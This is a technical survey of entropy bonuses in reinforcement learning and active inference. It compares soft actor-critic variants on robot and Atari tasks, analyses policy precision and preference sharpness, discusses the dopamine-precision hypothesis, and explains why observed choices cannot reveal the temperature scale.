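Yu and colleagues went on to compare the three versions on a wide range of simulated tasks, with nine training runs for each.

| Tasks | SAC compared with SACLite | SACZero |
|---|---|---|
| Four robot-arm tasks | Much worse at pushing a box and at picking one up | Matched SACLite at pushing, worse at sliding and picking up |
| Four standard walking and running robots | Almost identical | Better than SAC only on the cheetah |
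| Eight tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite | Much worse on three, almost identical on five | No better than SAC |
| Six navigation tasks with a safety limit | Slower on four, failed to meet the limit on two | About as good as SACLite |

The robot-arm tasks have no early ending, so the agent can't gain entropy by prolonging them. Yu and colleagues suggest two other ways the entropy reward might do harm. First, the average bonus changes as the algorithm adjusts α, which shifts every value the network is trying to learn. With the discount factor of 0.98 used on these tasks, a change of 0.1 in the average bonus eventually changes every value by 5. SACZero prevents this by subtracting the average, and it did as well as SACLite at pushing. Second, differences in entropy between states may distract the agent from its task, which would explain why SACZero still did worse than SACLite at sliding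 a puck and at picking up a box.

In the safety tasks, a robot had to reach a goal while breaking a safety rule at most once every 2,000 steps. The algorithm adjusted the weight of the safety penalty during training. SAC had particular trouble in the two tasks that involved pushing an object, where it still broke the rule too often at the end of training. Since SACZero did about as well as SACLite, the main cause seems to be the change in the average bonus, which happened while the penalty weight was also changing.

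Soft actor-critic first became popular on the walking and running robots. The entropy reward made almost no difference for these robots, even though three of the four can end an episode early by falling into an unhealthy position. This may be why users of the algorithm had paid little attention to reward inflation.

Two smaller comparisons had been inconclusive. On six Atari games, Schulman and colleagues found that including entropy in the values performed the same as leaving it out, or possibly better. Another group tried it on one Atari game and a pole-balancing task, and saw a benefit only on pole balancing, with some settings.

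### Video games and the temperature controller

Asad, Babanezhad and Vaswani (2025) ran a much larger test in *Dissecting Discrete Soft Actor-Critic*, using games where the agent chooses from a list of button presses. The version of soft actor-critic for such tasks had done poorly on Atari games. Asad and colleagues removed entropy from the values, kept it in the policy update and left the automatic temperature on. Scores rose substantially across 20 Atari games and across 20 other console games with 18 to 468 actions.

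The modified agent scored 0.92 on the Atari games, where 1 is human performance. DQN, a standard algorithm that learns values without an entropy bonus, scored 0.78. (These scores average the middle half of all runs.) On ten games chosen because exploration is hard, the modified agent scored 0.70 and DQN scored 0.47. Agents without an entropy reward can therefore still explore well.

These results are weaker evidence that the entropy reward makes agents seek out randomness. In a closer study of four games, the standard version did badly on two, where its policy lost nearly all its entropy during training. If the agent were seeking too much randomness, its entropy should have stayed too high. Adjusting the temperature α more slowly helped, and with a fixed α tuned for each game, agents performed well with or without entropy in their values. The poor performance therefore seems to come from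 combining an entropy reward with automatic adjustment of α.

A small entropy reward may even help. Asad and colleagues tried four nonzero weights for the entropy in the values while α still controlled the entropy cost. Choosing the best weight for each game raised the score from 0.92 to 0.95, but the uncertainty ranges overlap almost completely, and picking the best of four settings would raise the score somewhat by chance.

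Removing entropy from the policy update as well made every method fail at first, because the policies became predictable too soon. Several recovered when they made ten policy updates at a time instead of one, and the best scored 1.12. The methods that recovered limit how far the policy moves from its previous version. Soft actor-critic has no such limit, and its score stayed near zero. So even entropy in the policy update is only one way to keep a policy from becoming predictable too soon.

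### When the better state needs precision

In most of these experiments, α changed during training, so the harm could come from the learning process. In the earlier example from Zhang and colleagues, the entropy bonus changes the optimal policy itself. At α = 1, the agent prefers a bad state, where every action loses 1, to a good state, where a precise action earns 1 and any other action loses 20.

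To see how this depends on temperature, note that the safe range in the good state has a width of 0.2, while the whole range in the bad state has a width of 2. The penalty of 20 makes unsafe actions so unlikely that we can ignore them. Leaving out the discount factor, the soft values are

V(good) = 1 + α ln 0.2 and V(bad) = −1 + α ln 2.

The good state is better by 2 − α ln 10, where α is the temperature. This advantage falls to zero at α = 2/ln 10 ≈ 0.87, and above that temperature the agent prefers a guaranteed loss.

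| α | Soft value of the good state | Soft value of the bad state | Chance that the exact policy enters the good state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.68 | −0.86 | 99.95% |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | −0.65 | 85% |
| 0.87 | −0.40 | −0.40 | 50% |
| 1 | −0.61 | −0.31 | 42% |
| 2 | −2.22 | 0.39 | 21% |

The odds of entering the good state are exp(2/α) to 10, where 2 is the difference in reward between the two states and 10 is the ratio of their widths. The widths don't affect the odds for an agent with only an entropy cost, so at α = 1 its odds are e² to 1 in favor of the good state.

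The agent that Zhang and colleagues trained with soft actor-critic entered the bad state almost every time, although the exact policy at α = 1 does so only 58% of the time. The trained agent had to choose its actions from a squashed normal distribution, which has a single peak here. This restriction also makes the good state less attractive, because a normal distribution has to be much narrower than the safe range to avoid the penalty of 20, so it has even less entropy there than the exact policy.

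### How bad the optimal policy can become

The theorem by Zhang and colleagues about adding states, mentioned earlier, generalizes this example. The construction starts from any task with continuous actions, any temperature and any state s:

1. Insert a new state between s and each state s′ that can follow it.
2. In the new state, let one interval of actions lead on to s′ and let another interval end the episode with a fixed reward.
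3. The soft value of the new state is α log(w₁ exp(Q₁/α) + w₂ exp(Q₂/α)), where w₁ and w₂ are the widths of the two intervals and Q₁ and Q₂ are the values of continuing and stopping. By choosing the widths and the final reward, we can give the new state any soft value.
4. Choose these soft values so that the softmax in s gives whatever policy we want, while the soft value of s stays the same. The policy in every other original state then stays the same too.

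An agent that maximizes only reward ignores the widths and chooses the interval with the higher value. The construction makes this the interval that continues to s′ and adjusts its reward to cancel the extra step of discounting. The reward-optimal policy in s is therefore the same as before.

Repeating this at every state gives a task in which the entropy-optimal policy earns as little as the worst policy in the original task, while the best policy for reward earns as much as before. This is consistent with the earlier guarantee that an entropy bonus reduces reward by at most α log n in a single choice, because that guarantee applies only when the number of actions n is finite.

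The theorem shows that no general guarantee exists for continuous actions, but it doesn't show how common such tasks are. The added states depend on α, so a designer who found this problem in a real task could lower the temperature or multiply all the rewards by a large constant. Either change would help only if the agent could still explore well enough to learn.

### Vehicles, quadrotors and a four-legged robot

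Tasks that need precise control have a similar structure. A vehicle sliding off a track may have only a few useful actions left. Once it has left the track, most actions are about equally bad, so acting randomly does little further harm.

Zhang and colleagues compared soft actor-critic with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which they ran without an entropy term, on three such tasks. A vehicle had to follow a curved track at high speed, a quadrotor drone had to follow a path by setting the speed of each of its four rotors, and a four-legged robot had to walk by controlling eight joints. PPO did better on all three. Soft actor-critic learned well in a simpler version of the quadrotor task, where the agent didn't have to balance two of the rotors.

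PPO differs from soft actor-critic in many ways besides entropy, so Zhang and colleagues trained a second set of values without entropy, on the data that the soft actor-critic agent had collected. They then looked at moments when the agent needed to correct its course. In one, when the vehicle was about to leave the track, the values with entropy favored steering further away from it, while the values without entropy were high only for a small group of actions that braked and steered back. PPO chose one of these actions. The soft actor-critic agent's data was therefore enough to find the right action, but including entropy in the values obscured it.

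As a further test, they built a version called SAC-AdaEnt, which works as follows:

1. Train one set of values with entropy and another without it.
2. In each state, sample several actions and compare how the two sets of values rate them.
3. If the ratings are similar, update the policy with the values that include entropy. If they differ too much, use the values without entropy.

The policy update includes an entropy term in either case, so the method removes the entropy reward only in states where that reward would change the agent's choices a lot. An automatic α has the same value in every state. The table gives average returns, where higher is better, and their standard deviations.

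| Algorithm | Vehicle | Quadrotor | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, α = 0.2 | −2,004 ± 868 | −475 ± 245 | 3,484 ± 324 |
| SAC, automatic α | −1,552 ± 637 | −667 ± 233 | 2,572 ± 901 |
| SAC-AdaEnt | −1,250 ± 725 | −248 ± 45 | 3,285 ± 958 |

SAC-AdaEnt did best on both the vehicle and the quadrotor. The quadrotor result is clearer, because the vehicle results vary so much that their ranges overlap. The same change also improved soft Q-learning, another maximum-entropy algorithm, on both tasks. Tuning the temperature automatically helped on the vehicle but not on the quadrotor. Zhang and colleagues present SAC-AdaEnt as a test of their explanation, not as a practical algorithm, because comparing the two sets of values becomes too hard with many action dimensions.

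### When the distortion helps

Soft actor-critic did better than PPO on three other tasks, and Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the same distortion. In Hopper, the task in the last column of the table, a simulated one-legged robot has to hop forward. At one point in training, the values without entropy favored stable poses. Adding entropy led the robot to lean forward, which was risky and looked worse at the time but let it discover a faster way to move.

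In the second task, an agent has to get past a wall to reach a goal. It earns reward for getting closer, which draws it to the front of the wall, but a single large step to the side would take it past the end. Soft actor-critic went around the wall, while PPO stayed in front of it and became less and less random, which made finding the way around even less likely. The third task is Acrobot, a two-part arm that has to swing upright and stay there. Both algorithms learned to swing the arm up, but PPO kept letting it fall.

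SAC-AdaEnt kept most of these advantages. It scored about the same as soft actor-critic on the wall task (501.5 against 502.0). Its averages were lower on Hopper and higher on Acrobot, but the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. This suggests that an agent can drop the entropy reward in the states where it distorts the values most and still keep most of its benefit.

These comparisons don't show that the benefit comes from entropy in the values. PPO also lacked an entropy cost, which alone might have kept the agent random enough to find its way around the wall. On Hopper, Yu and colleagues found almost identical learning curves with and without the entropy reward. Soft actor-critic may well have benefited from leaning forward, but agents can evidently learn to hop just as well without counting future entropy as reward.

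### Robustness and prior data

Another claimed benefit of maximum-entropy learning is robustness to changes in the environment, which a 2021 theorem supports under certain conditions. Yu and colleagues tested whether this benefit needs the entropy reward. They trained agents to cross a square between opposite corners while avoiding two penalty areas, then tested them with an L-shaped obstacle added. Over 500 episodes, the agent trained with the entropy reward averaged a return of 9.46, and the agent trained with only the entropy cost averaged 9.68. The best possible return without the obstacle is about 10.3.

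The difference of 0.22 on a single task is too small to show that removing the entropy reward makes agents more robust. But both agents handled the obstacle well, so the entropy cost was enough here. Yu and colleagues also tested the agents on a reward that penalizes predictable actions, and SACLite again did well without training on it. They had no theoretical explanation for these results.

Whether to keep entropy in the values may also depend on what data the agent starts with. *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2023) describes agents that learn from their own experience and from existing recordings at the same time. On its hardest tasks, such as moving a ball with a robot hand and guiding a four-legged robot through a large maze, including entropy in the values always made performance worse. The paper recommends leaving the entropy reward out as a starting point,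 but its method still used an entropy term elsewhere.

However, *EXPO* (2025) found that adding entropy to the values could improve performance when the existing data set was small. Its explanation is that an agent with little data has to explore more broadly, so preferring states where it can act randomly may help it find what the data doesn't cover.

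## Precision in active inference

For an agent trained with an entropy bonus, the only scale that matters is the ratio of its rewards to its temperature. An active inference agent has two scales. The sharpness of its log preferences depends on how much more probability it assigns to the outcomes it favors than to the rest. Its policy precision γ determines how reliably it picks the plan with the best score. In the simplest problems, sharpness and precision have exactly the same effect.

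### Where the two scales come apart

An active inference agent usually compares plans, which are fixed sequences of actions. (Much of the literature calls a plan a policy, hence "policy precision".) Each plan has an expected free energy G, and lower is better. Millidge and colleagues divide it into two parts:

G = −E[log preference] − expected information gain.

The first part is low when the plan is likely to bring about favored outcomes. The information gain, measured in nats, is how much the agent expects to learn about the hidden state of the world. The agent picks each plan with a probability proportional to exp(−γG), so γ is an inverse temperature. *Active Inference and Auditory Hallucinations* describes γ as the agent's confidence in its beliefs about plans.

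Suppose plan A is certain to produce an outcome with a preferred probability of 0.8, and plan B is certain to produce one with a preferred probability of 0.2. The agent learns nothing from either plan. G is 0.223 for A and 1.609 for B, a difference of ln 4, so at γ = 1 the agent is four times as likely to pick A. Doubling γ squares these odds, making them 16 to 1. Doubling the log preferences also gives 16 to 1, because it squares the ratio between the two preferred probabilities.

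Suppose plan B also takes the agent past a signpost, where it learns something about its surroundings. The agent has no preference about which message it reads. The table gives the odds of A against B.

| | No signpost | Signpost worth 0.5 nats | Signpost worth 2 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original settings | 4 | 2.4 | 0.54 |
| γ doubled | 16 | 5.9 | 0.29 |
| Log preferences doubled | 16 | 9.7 | 2.2 |

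Doubling γ doubles the whole difference in score between the plans, while doubling the log preferences doubles only the part that comes from outcomes and leaves the part that comes from information unchanged. When the signpost is worth 2 nats, the agent favors plan B. A higher γ makes it more likely to choose B, but sharper preferences make it switch to A.

We can also express both scales in units of reward. Suppose the log preferences are β times a reward, plus a constant. One nat of information is then worth 1/β units of reward to the agent, and one nat of randomness in its choice of plan is worth 1/(βγ). So β affects both values, while γ affects only the second. Sajid and colleagues note that reinforcement learning usually needs a temperature to weigh external reward against an agent's own motivation to explore, and that the precision of the agent's prior beliefs plays this role in active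 inference. According to *Computational mechanisms of curiosity and goal-directed exploration*, the balance between reward and information depends on how precise the preferences are and how uncertain the agent is about the world.

### Why an uncertain outcome can score better

If the agent can see the state of the world directly, seeing it removes all uncertainty about it. The expected information gain of a plan is then simply the entropy of the states it may lead to. Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, therefore write G in this case as a KL divergence,

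G = D(q‖p) = −E[log p] − H(q),

where q is the distribution of states that the agent expects from the plan and p is its preferred distribution.

This makes the agent favor dispersed outcomes. Suppose its preferences assign a probability of 0.8 to one outcome and 0.2 to another. One lever always produces the first outcome, and a second lever produces the two at random with those same probabilities. The second lever matches the preferences exactly, so its G is 0. The first has a G of 0.223, which is worse. The random lever's expected log preference is 0.277 nats lower than the certain lever's, but its entropy is 0.500 nats higher.

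A higher γ makes the agent pull the random lever more reliably. At γ = 1 it prefers that lever by 1.25 to 1, and at γ = 10 by 9.3 to 1. The agent's choice becomes more predictable while the outcome stays just as random. Sharper preferences reverse the ranking:

| Log preferences multiplied by | Preferred proportions | G of the certain lever | G of the 80/20 lever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% and 20% | 0.223 | 0 |
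| 2 | 94.1% and 5.9% | 0.061 | 0.115 |
| 4 | 99.6% and 0.4% | 0.004 | 0.613 |

The switch comes at a factor of about 1.8. Even after the switch, a lever that gave the favored outcome 94.1% of the time would beat the certain one in the second row by only 0.061.

The agent is right to prefer a lever that hits the 0.8 if that number is a target frequency. If it instead measures how much the agent likes the outcome, the agent is accepting worse outcomes on average for the sake of variety.

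### When active inference maximizes reward

Da Costa and colleagues set the preferred probability of each state in proportion to exp(βR), where R is the state's reward. Minimizing G then means maximizing E[R] + H(q)/β, so 1/β is how much reward one unit of outcome entropy is worth. As β grows without limit, this value falls to zero and the best-scoring plan is one that maximizes expected reward. If several plans tie, the agent takes the one whose future states have the most entropy. With hidden states, the tie-break subtracts the uncertainty about observations that would remain if the states were known, so noise that carries no information about the state does not count in a plan's favor.

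The agent may still fail to get the most reward over several steps. In the standard scheme, it scores fixed plans and, for each action, adds up exp(−G) over the plans that begin with it. Suppose the agent can take a safe reward of 0.8 or enter a game in which a coin flip determines which of two buttons gives a reward of 1. The agent sees the coin before it presses a button, so it could always win. But a fixed plan specifies the button in advance and wins only half the time, so each plan for the game is worth 0.5 and the agent takes the safe reward. Da Costa and colleagues prove that the standard scheme is optimal in the limit when the agent plans one step ahead, but not beyond. In a recursive version called sophisticated inference, the agent plans on the assumption that it will choose the best action in whatever state it reaches. In the same limit, this version maximizes reward over any finite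 number of steps.

These results assume that the agent knows how the environment works and infers hidden states exactly. They also concern only the limit. With β fixed at an ordinary value, an agent using either version can still prefer an uncertain outcome to a better certain one.

### Entropy of actions and entropy of outcomes

In control as inference, the temperature sets the weight on the entropy of the agent's actions. In active inference with visible states, the sharpness of the preferences sets the weight on the entropy of outcomes. When two actions lead to the same result, choosing randomly between them earns an action-entropy bonus but no outcome-entropy bonus. Pulling a lever with a random result earns an outcome-entropy bonus even if it is the agent's only option. The outcome term therefore includes the environment's randomness, which Ziebart's causal entropy leaves out.

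Outcome entropy also doesn't change when a programmer gives an action a second name, but the softmax over plans still assigns more total probability to a plan that the software lists twice.

Millidge and colleagues moved an active inference agent's preferences from its prior beliefs about observations into the likelihood, the part of the model that links observations to states. The information gain term disappeared, and the objective became the one used in control as inference with visible states. They also found that an active inference agent that chooses a policy instead of a fixed plan has the same penalty on predictable actions as in control as inference. This agent therefore has reason both to vary its actions and to seek information. Control as inference provides only random exploration, while information gain directs the agent toward informative observations.

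### Soft and hard goals in a small maze

The 2025 study *Prior preferences in active inference agents* tested how the sharpness of preferences affects agents that are still learning. The agents started in the top left corner of a 3×3 grid and had four moves to reach the bottom right. They could see where they were but had to learn what each action did. Six of the 256 possible plans reached the goal.

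Agents with hard preferences put nearly all the preferred probability on one square, while agents with soft preferences spread it according to distance from the goal. Half of each group kept the same preferred distribution at every step, and the other half had goal shaping, in which the preferred distribution changed at each step to mark out a route. The study trained ten agents of each of the four kinds for 200 episodes.

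| Preferences | Result |
|---|---|
| Hard, with a route | All ten agents succeeded in every episode from the eighth on |
| Soft, with a route | Slower to learn, with occasional failures even after episode 17 |
| Soft, no route | On the goal square 15% of the time |
| Hard, no route | On the goal square 14.2% of the time |

An agent could be on the goal square at most 20% of the time, because getting there took all four moves. Both groups without a route got much worse around episode 50 before recovering. Agents with hard preferences did clearly better than those with soft preferences when they had a route. Without a route, agents with soft preferences did slightly better, but the difference could easily be chance.

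The study attributes the failures to the same tendency to favor spread-out predictions. An agent that has rarely tried a plan doesn't know where it leads, so its predictions are spread over many squares. A spread-out prediction has a lower KL divergence from a sharply peaked preference than a confident prediction of the wrong square does. The agent can therefore favor a plan because it knows little about it.

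In a simplified calculation, the effect is strong enough to make a completely unfamiliar plan score better than a familiar one that solves the maze. Suppose the preferred probability is 99% for the goal and 0.125% for each of the other eight squares. The penalty for a step is 6.68 nats if the agent is certain to land on a wrong square, but only 3.75 if it considers all nine squares equally likely. The familiar plan takes three steps on wrong squares and one on the goal, for a total penalty of about 20.1 nats. The unfamiliar plan's total over four steps is 15.0.

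Softer preferences, the remedy suggested in the study, don't help in this calculation. If preference falls by a factor of e with each step away from the goal, the familiar solution scores 9.3 and the unfamiliar plan 2.5, where lower is better. Sharper preferences do eventually work, because the penalty for wrong squares grows while the entropy of the unfamiliar plan stays the same, but the preferred probability of each wrong square would have to fall below about one in seven million. Marking out a route is much more effective, since the right plan then matches the preferences at every step.

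Other parts of the agent's design limited the damage. The agent also considers how well each plan fits its observations and its model of the world, which counts against plans with very uncertain results. It then picks the action with the most total probability across all plans, so one badly misjudged plan rarely determines its action. Trying unfamiliar plans also had a benefit, since agents without a route eventually discovered all six solutions, while those with a route learned less about the maze.

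### Do people prefer uncertain outcomes?

In *Evidence for surprise minimization over value maximization in choice behavior*, Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues (2015) looked for the same preference in people. Twenty hungry students each made 300 choices between two sets of one to four snacks. They knew they would receive one random snack from one of the sets they had chosen. The experiment used the six snacks in the middle of each student's ranking, so none was a clear favorite. In half of the choices, the two sets had similar average ratings but different numbers of snacks.

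A student who cared only about the average rating would have been almost indifferent in those cases. An agent that minimizes KL divergence should prefer the larger set, because its outcome has more entropy. Both the average rating and the entropy predicted the students' choices, after controlling for the variation in ratings within each set. Schwartenbeck and colleagues found that when active inference predicted a clear preference but expected utility did not, students chose as active inference predicted 75% of the time.

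The 75% is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the researchers fitted and compared both models on the same choices. A person who simply likes to see more items would also choose the same way, because the entropy of a set depends only on how many snacks it contains. A second experiment replaced the snacks with colored squares that had no value. Its 19 participants tended to choose sets with more colors, which fits either explanation.

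Schwartenbeck and colleagues accept that a utility model could include a bonus for variety, but argue that active inference requires one. The theory determines the direction of the effect, but the size depends on how sharp each person's preferences are, which the researchers estimated from the choices.

### Precision as confidence

A designer can fix γ, but many active inference models treat it as something the agent infers. The agent starts with a gamma distribution over γ, a standard distribution for positive quantities. It has a shape parameter, which we call a, and in the models below its mean is also a. In a 2014 brain-imaging study, Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues (2014), in *The Dopaminergic Midbrain Encodes the Expected Certainty about Desired Outcomes*, used this update:

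γ = a/(1 + Ḡ).

Here G is the KL divergence between the outcomes the agent expects and those it prefers, and Ḡ is the average of G over plans, weighted by how likely the agent is to choose each one. When the expected outcomes are closer to the preferred ones, Ḡ is smaller and γ is higher. Since the probabilities of the plans also depend on γ, the agent repeats the calculation until the values converge.

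In the earlier example of plans A and B, without the signpost and with a = 4, the update settles at γ ≈ 3.2, and the agent prefers A by about 88 to 1. If an unavoidable setback then makes both plans worse by 1 nat, the inferred γ falls to about 1.7 and the odds fall to about 11 to 1. A fixed γ would have left the odds unchanged. The agent acts more randomly because its prospects are worse, even though the difference between its plans hasn't changed.

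Preference sharpness and γ are separate parameters of the model, but changing the sharpness can also change γ when the agent infers it. In the original example, doubling the log preferences raises γ from 3.2 to 3.8, because the favored outcome is available and fits the sharper preferences better. If only the less favored outcome were available, the same change would lower γ from 1.5 to 1.0.

Schwartenbeck and colleagues present this as an improvement on the usual softmax, because the agent optimizes its precision instead of relying on an arbitrary temperature. But someone still has to choose a value for a. In the snack experiment, the students had nothing to update from one moment to the next, so the prior precision acted as an ordinary inverse temperature, which the researchers estimated separately for each student. Soft actor-critic's automatic temperature has a similar limitation, since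 the designer still chooses an entropy target.

### The dopamine hypothesis

Nerve cells in the midbrain release dopamine, a chemical that affects learning and motivation. In the best-known theory, bursts of dopamine signal the difference between the reward an animal receives and the reward it expected, and this reward prediction error drives learning. *The anatomy of choice* (Friston, Schwartenbeck and colleagues, 2014) describes a model of decision-making that underlies a different proposal, that dopamine encodes the expected precision of beliefs about plans.

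*Dopamine, reward learning, and active inference* (FitzGerald, Dolan and Friston, 2015) gives three reasons to link dopamine to the precision γ. Dopamine modulates the activity of other nerve cells, much as γ multiplies the scores of plans. It also acts on brain regions involved in action and motivation. And when an agent infers γ, the changes in γ resemble recordings from dopamine cells.

In a simulation meant to show how the precision γ resembles dopamine activity, an agent saw one of two cues, chose one of two responses and, after a delay, either won or didn't. Before learning, γ jumped when the agent won. After learning, it jumped at the cue that predicted a win, hardly changed when the expected win arrived, and dropped if the win failed to come. Dopamine cells show the same pattern, which is the main evidence for the prediction-error theory. In the simulation, the jump in γ moved directly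 from the win to the cue. In many prediction-error models, the dopamine response instead moves back gradually through the delay, so recordings of dopamine cells during the delay could help distinguish the theories.

To imitate a lack of dopamine, FitzGerald and colleagues then held γ at 0.1 for 32 trials. The agent chose almost without regard to the outcome, but it still learned which responses led to reward. Its choices improved as soon as they let γ vary normally again. This fits experiments in which a lack of dopamine harms performance more than learning, a result that is hard to explain if dopamine is the learning signal.

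They imitated artificial stimulation of dopamine cells by setting γ to 16 when the outcome appeared. In their model, a high γ biases the agent's estimate of the current state toward states with high value. The agent therefore concluded that it had won when it hadn't, because a win would explain its high confidence. In another simulation, one response was never rewarded but always triggered the stimulation, while the other was rewarded half the time. The agent came to prefer the response that was never rewarded, just as animals learn to prefer actions that trigger stimulation of their dopamine cells.

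According to a third theory, incentive salience, dopamine makes rewards wanted. FitzGerald and colleagues argue that this theory explains the loss of performance but not why dopamine cells respond as if to prediction errors, or why stimulation creates a lasting preference. They also acknowledge that the precision hypothesis explains some important findings poorly. Their simulations show that the hypothesis can reproduce known results, but they chose the artificial values of γ themselves and had to assume how quickly dopamine's effect on γ fades.

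### Testing the hypothesis in people

The 2014 brain-imaging study tested the hypothesis on human volunteers. In each game, a person could accept an offer of 9 to 35 pence or wait for an offer of 80 pence. Waiting risked losing everything, and the risk grew with each of the game's four or eight rounds. Schwartenbeck and colleagues scanned 26 people and analyzed data from 24. The participants had already practiced the game for an hour and had little left to learn, so the experiment mainly concerned how they planned.

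A model that minimized KL divergence explained 81% of the variance in choices, compared with 78% for one that maximized expected utility. The KL model did better for 21 of the 24 people. People with higher prior precision waited longer for the large offer (correlation 0.45).

The researchers then compared each person's inferred γ with activity in two midbrain areas that contain about 90% of the brain's dopamine-releasing projection neurons. Activity rose with γ in both areas. When they added expected value and the current offer to the analysis, the effect of γ was still significant in one area (p < 0.04) but not quite in the other (p = 0.07). Neither expected value nor the current offer had a significant effect of its own.

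This supports the hypothesis only modestly. The scanner doesn't measure dopamine. The update rule also makes γ a direct function of how good the person's prospects are, so γ closely tracks expected value and is hard to separate from it. In the simulations, bursts of dopamine correspond to changes in γ, but in the scanner only the level of γ predicted activity, and changes in γ had no significant effect after correction. The simulations and both experiments also come from overlapping groups of researchers.

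The study provides little evidence about preference sharpness. Its model included a sensitivity to money, which sets how sharply a person prefers larger amounts. For 21 of the 24 people, the estimate of this sensitivity stayed within 0.5% of the value the researchers had assumed in advance, while prior precision ranged from 6.7 to 34.2. In the fitted model, the differences between people therefore came mostly from precision and from their beliefs about the risk of waiting, though some could actually have come from how much they wanted the money.

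Active inference researchers have proposed more than one version of the hypothesis. *The Anatomy of Inference* notes that dopamine could instead represent how imprecise the prior beliefs about plans are, and that more dopamine would promote action in the same way under either version. *Active Inference, homeostatic regulation and adaptive behavioural control* describes another account, from reinforcement learning, in which bursts of dopamine represent prediction errors and the slower background level represents the average reward an animal expects.

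*The phantastic organ* points out that when the only new information is about reward, dopamine should respond the same way whether it encodes precision or prediction error, since an unexpected reward raises confidence and a disappointment lowers it. A better test would give people or animals information that helps them choose but carries no reward. If dopamine encodes precision, it should respond to that information too.

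## What choices can reveal about scale and randomness

In the brain-imaging study, the researchers could estimate how precisely each person chose, but their estimates of how much people wanted money barely differed from the values they had assumed in advance. Anyone who sees only choices faces a similar problem, because strong preferences with a lot of randomness can produce the same behavior as weak preferences with little randomness.

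### One set of choices, many scales

Under a softmax, the odds of choosing A over B are exp((u(A) − u(B))/α), where u is utility and α is the temperature. If someone picks A 90% of the time, the odds are 9 to 1, so the difference in utility divided by α must be ln 9, or about 2.2. Any utility difference and temperature with that ratio fit the choices equally well.

| Utility of A | Utility of B | α | Chance of A | Average utility lost by not always choosing A |
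|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.22 | 0 | 0.1 | 90% | 0.022 |
| 2.2 | 0 | 1 | 90% | 0.22 |
| 22 | 0 | 10 | 90% | 2.2 |

We can infer the relative strengths of preferences from how often each option is chosen. If someone picks three options 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, the best beats the middle one by 0.69α and the middle one beats the worst by 1.10α, where α is the temperature. The second gap is about 1.6 times the first at any temperature. If they always picked the best option, we could infer only that it was the best.

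An outside unit, such as dollars, can fix the scale. If we assume that a person cares only about money and values every dollar equally, then choosing $1 over nothing 90% of the time implies a temperature of about $0.46 per nat. Transport researchers' estimates of how much people would pay to save an hour of travel also depend on similar assumptions. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026) notes that such estimates require a choice of scale, and that factors missing from the model must be unrelated to time and cost.

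### Inferring a reward function

Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from observed behavior, has this ambiguity and a further one. Both follow from the soft equations given earlier. Because the policy is a softmax, Q(s, a) = V(s) + α log π(a|s). Substituting this into Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + δE[V(s′)] gives

r(s, a) = α log π(a|s) + V(s) − δE[V(s′)].

The observer sees π but not α or V. Any positive α and any set of values V give a reward function that explains the behavior perfectly.

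*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) describes all the reward functions that fit a given policy. It also proves that an observer can recover the reward up to an added constant by watching agents pursue it under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments. Each discount factor or environment gives its own version of the equation above for the same r, which rules out most choices of V. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives exact conditions for recovering the reward from two and three agents.

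More environments don't reveal the temperature, though. If we multiply α, V and r by ten in every environment, all the equations still hold. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) therefore sets the temperature to 1, a standard convention, and measures rewards in the resulting units.

This convention is harmless if a designer trains a new agent on the inferred reward at the same temperature, but it matters when the designer adds another reward. Suppose a demonstrator picks A over B 90% of the time, and the designer subtracts 3 from A's reward because A uses more energy. If the assumed temperature was 1, A's inferred reward was 2.2 higher than B's, so the new agent picks A only 31% of the time. If the assumed temperature was 2, A's inferred reward was 4.4 higher, so the new agent still picks A 67% of the time.

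### When choices reveal an entropy bonus

Even without knowing the scale, an observer can test whether an agent's randomness fits an entropy bonus or some other reward for spreading out its choices. Fudenberg and colleagues consider an agent that chooses its probabilities p to maximize

Σ [u(z)p(z) − c(p(z))],

where the sum runs over the options z on a menu and c is a strictly convex cost function. If c(p) = α p log p, the total cost is −αH, and this is the maximum-entropy objective for a single choice.

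At the best probabilities, u(z) − c′(p(z)) is the same for every option on the menu. With the entropy cost, the difference in utility between two options therefore equals α times the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. This ratio doesn't depend on which other options are on the menu, which is Luce's IIA condition.

Other costs break the condition. Fudenberg and colleagues give the example of c(p) = −log p. With this cost, an option worth 1 is 1.62 times as likely as a single alternative worth 0, but only 1.10 times as likely as each of ten such alternatives. Under the entropy cost with α = 1, the ratio is 2.72 in both cases.

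They also give a weaker condition for the whole family of costs. The ratios can vary, but there must be one increasing function that, applied to all the probabilities, makes their ratios constant. If every option has a nonzero probability and the data include all menus of two and three options, the condition holds exactly when some utility function and some cost function explain the choices.

By their uniqueness theorem, if u and c explain a sufficiently rich set of choices, the only other pairs that do so are au + b and ac(p) + kp + d, with the same positive number a in both. The terms b, kp and d don't affect behavior. The shared factor a is the scale problem again, because perfect data could show that the cost is entropy, but not whether the utilities and the cost are both large or both small. Real data are never this rich, because the theorem needs infinitely many options.

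### Noise that produces the same frequencies

An agent that places no value on randomness can also make the same choices. In a random utility model, each option's utility receives a random shock every time the agent chooses, and the agent picks the option with the highest total. Suppose the shocks are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, in which the probability of a shock below x is exp(−exp(−x/α)). The choice probabilities are then exactly those of a softmax with temperature α.

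Economists use this model to study sequences of decisions and call it dynamic discrete choice. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Choice Probabilities* (2017) describes it as an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with a shock added to each action's reward. The shocks usually stand for things the agent knows and the analyst doesn't, such as a traveler's heavy suitcase on a particular morning.

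*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) derives the identities behind the equivalence, which show that the two models match term by term. Suppose A is worth 1 and B is worth 0, α = 1, and we shift the shocks to average zero. The agent picks A 73.1% of the time, and A's shock then averages 0.313. When it picks B, B's shock averages 1.313, because it must make up for B's lower utility. Utility plus shock averages 1.313 in both cases, which is the soft value of the choice. Over all choices, the shock of the chosen option averages 0.582, which is the entropy of the policy in nats. In one model, this 0.582 is a reward for acting randomly. In the other, it is the benefit of picking whichever option happens to be better at the time.

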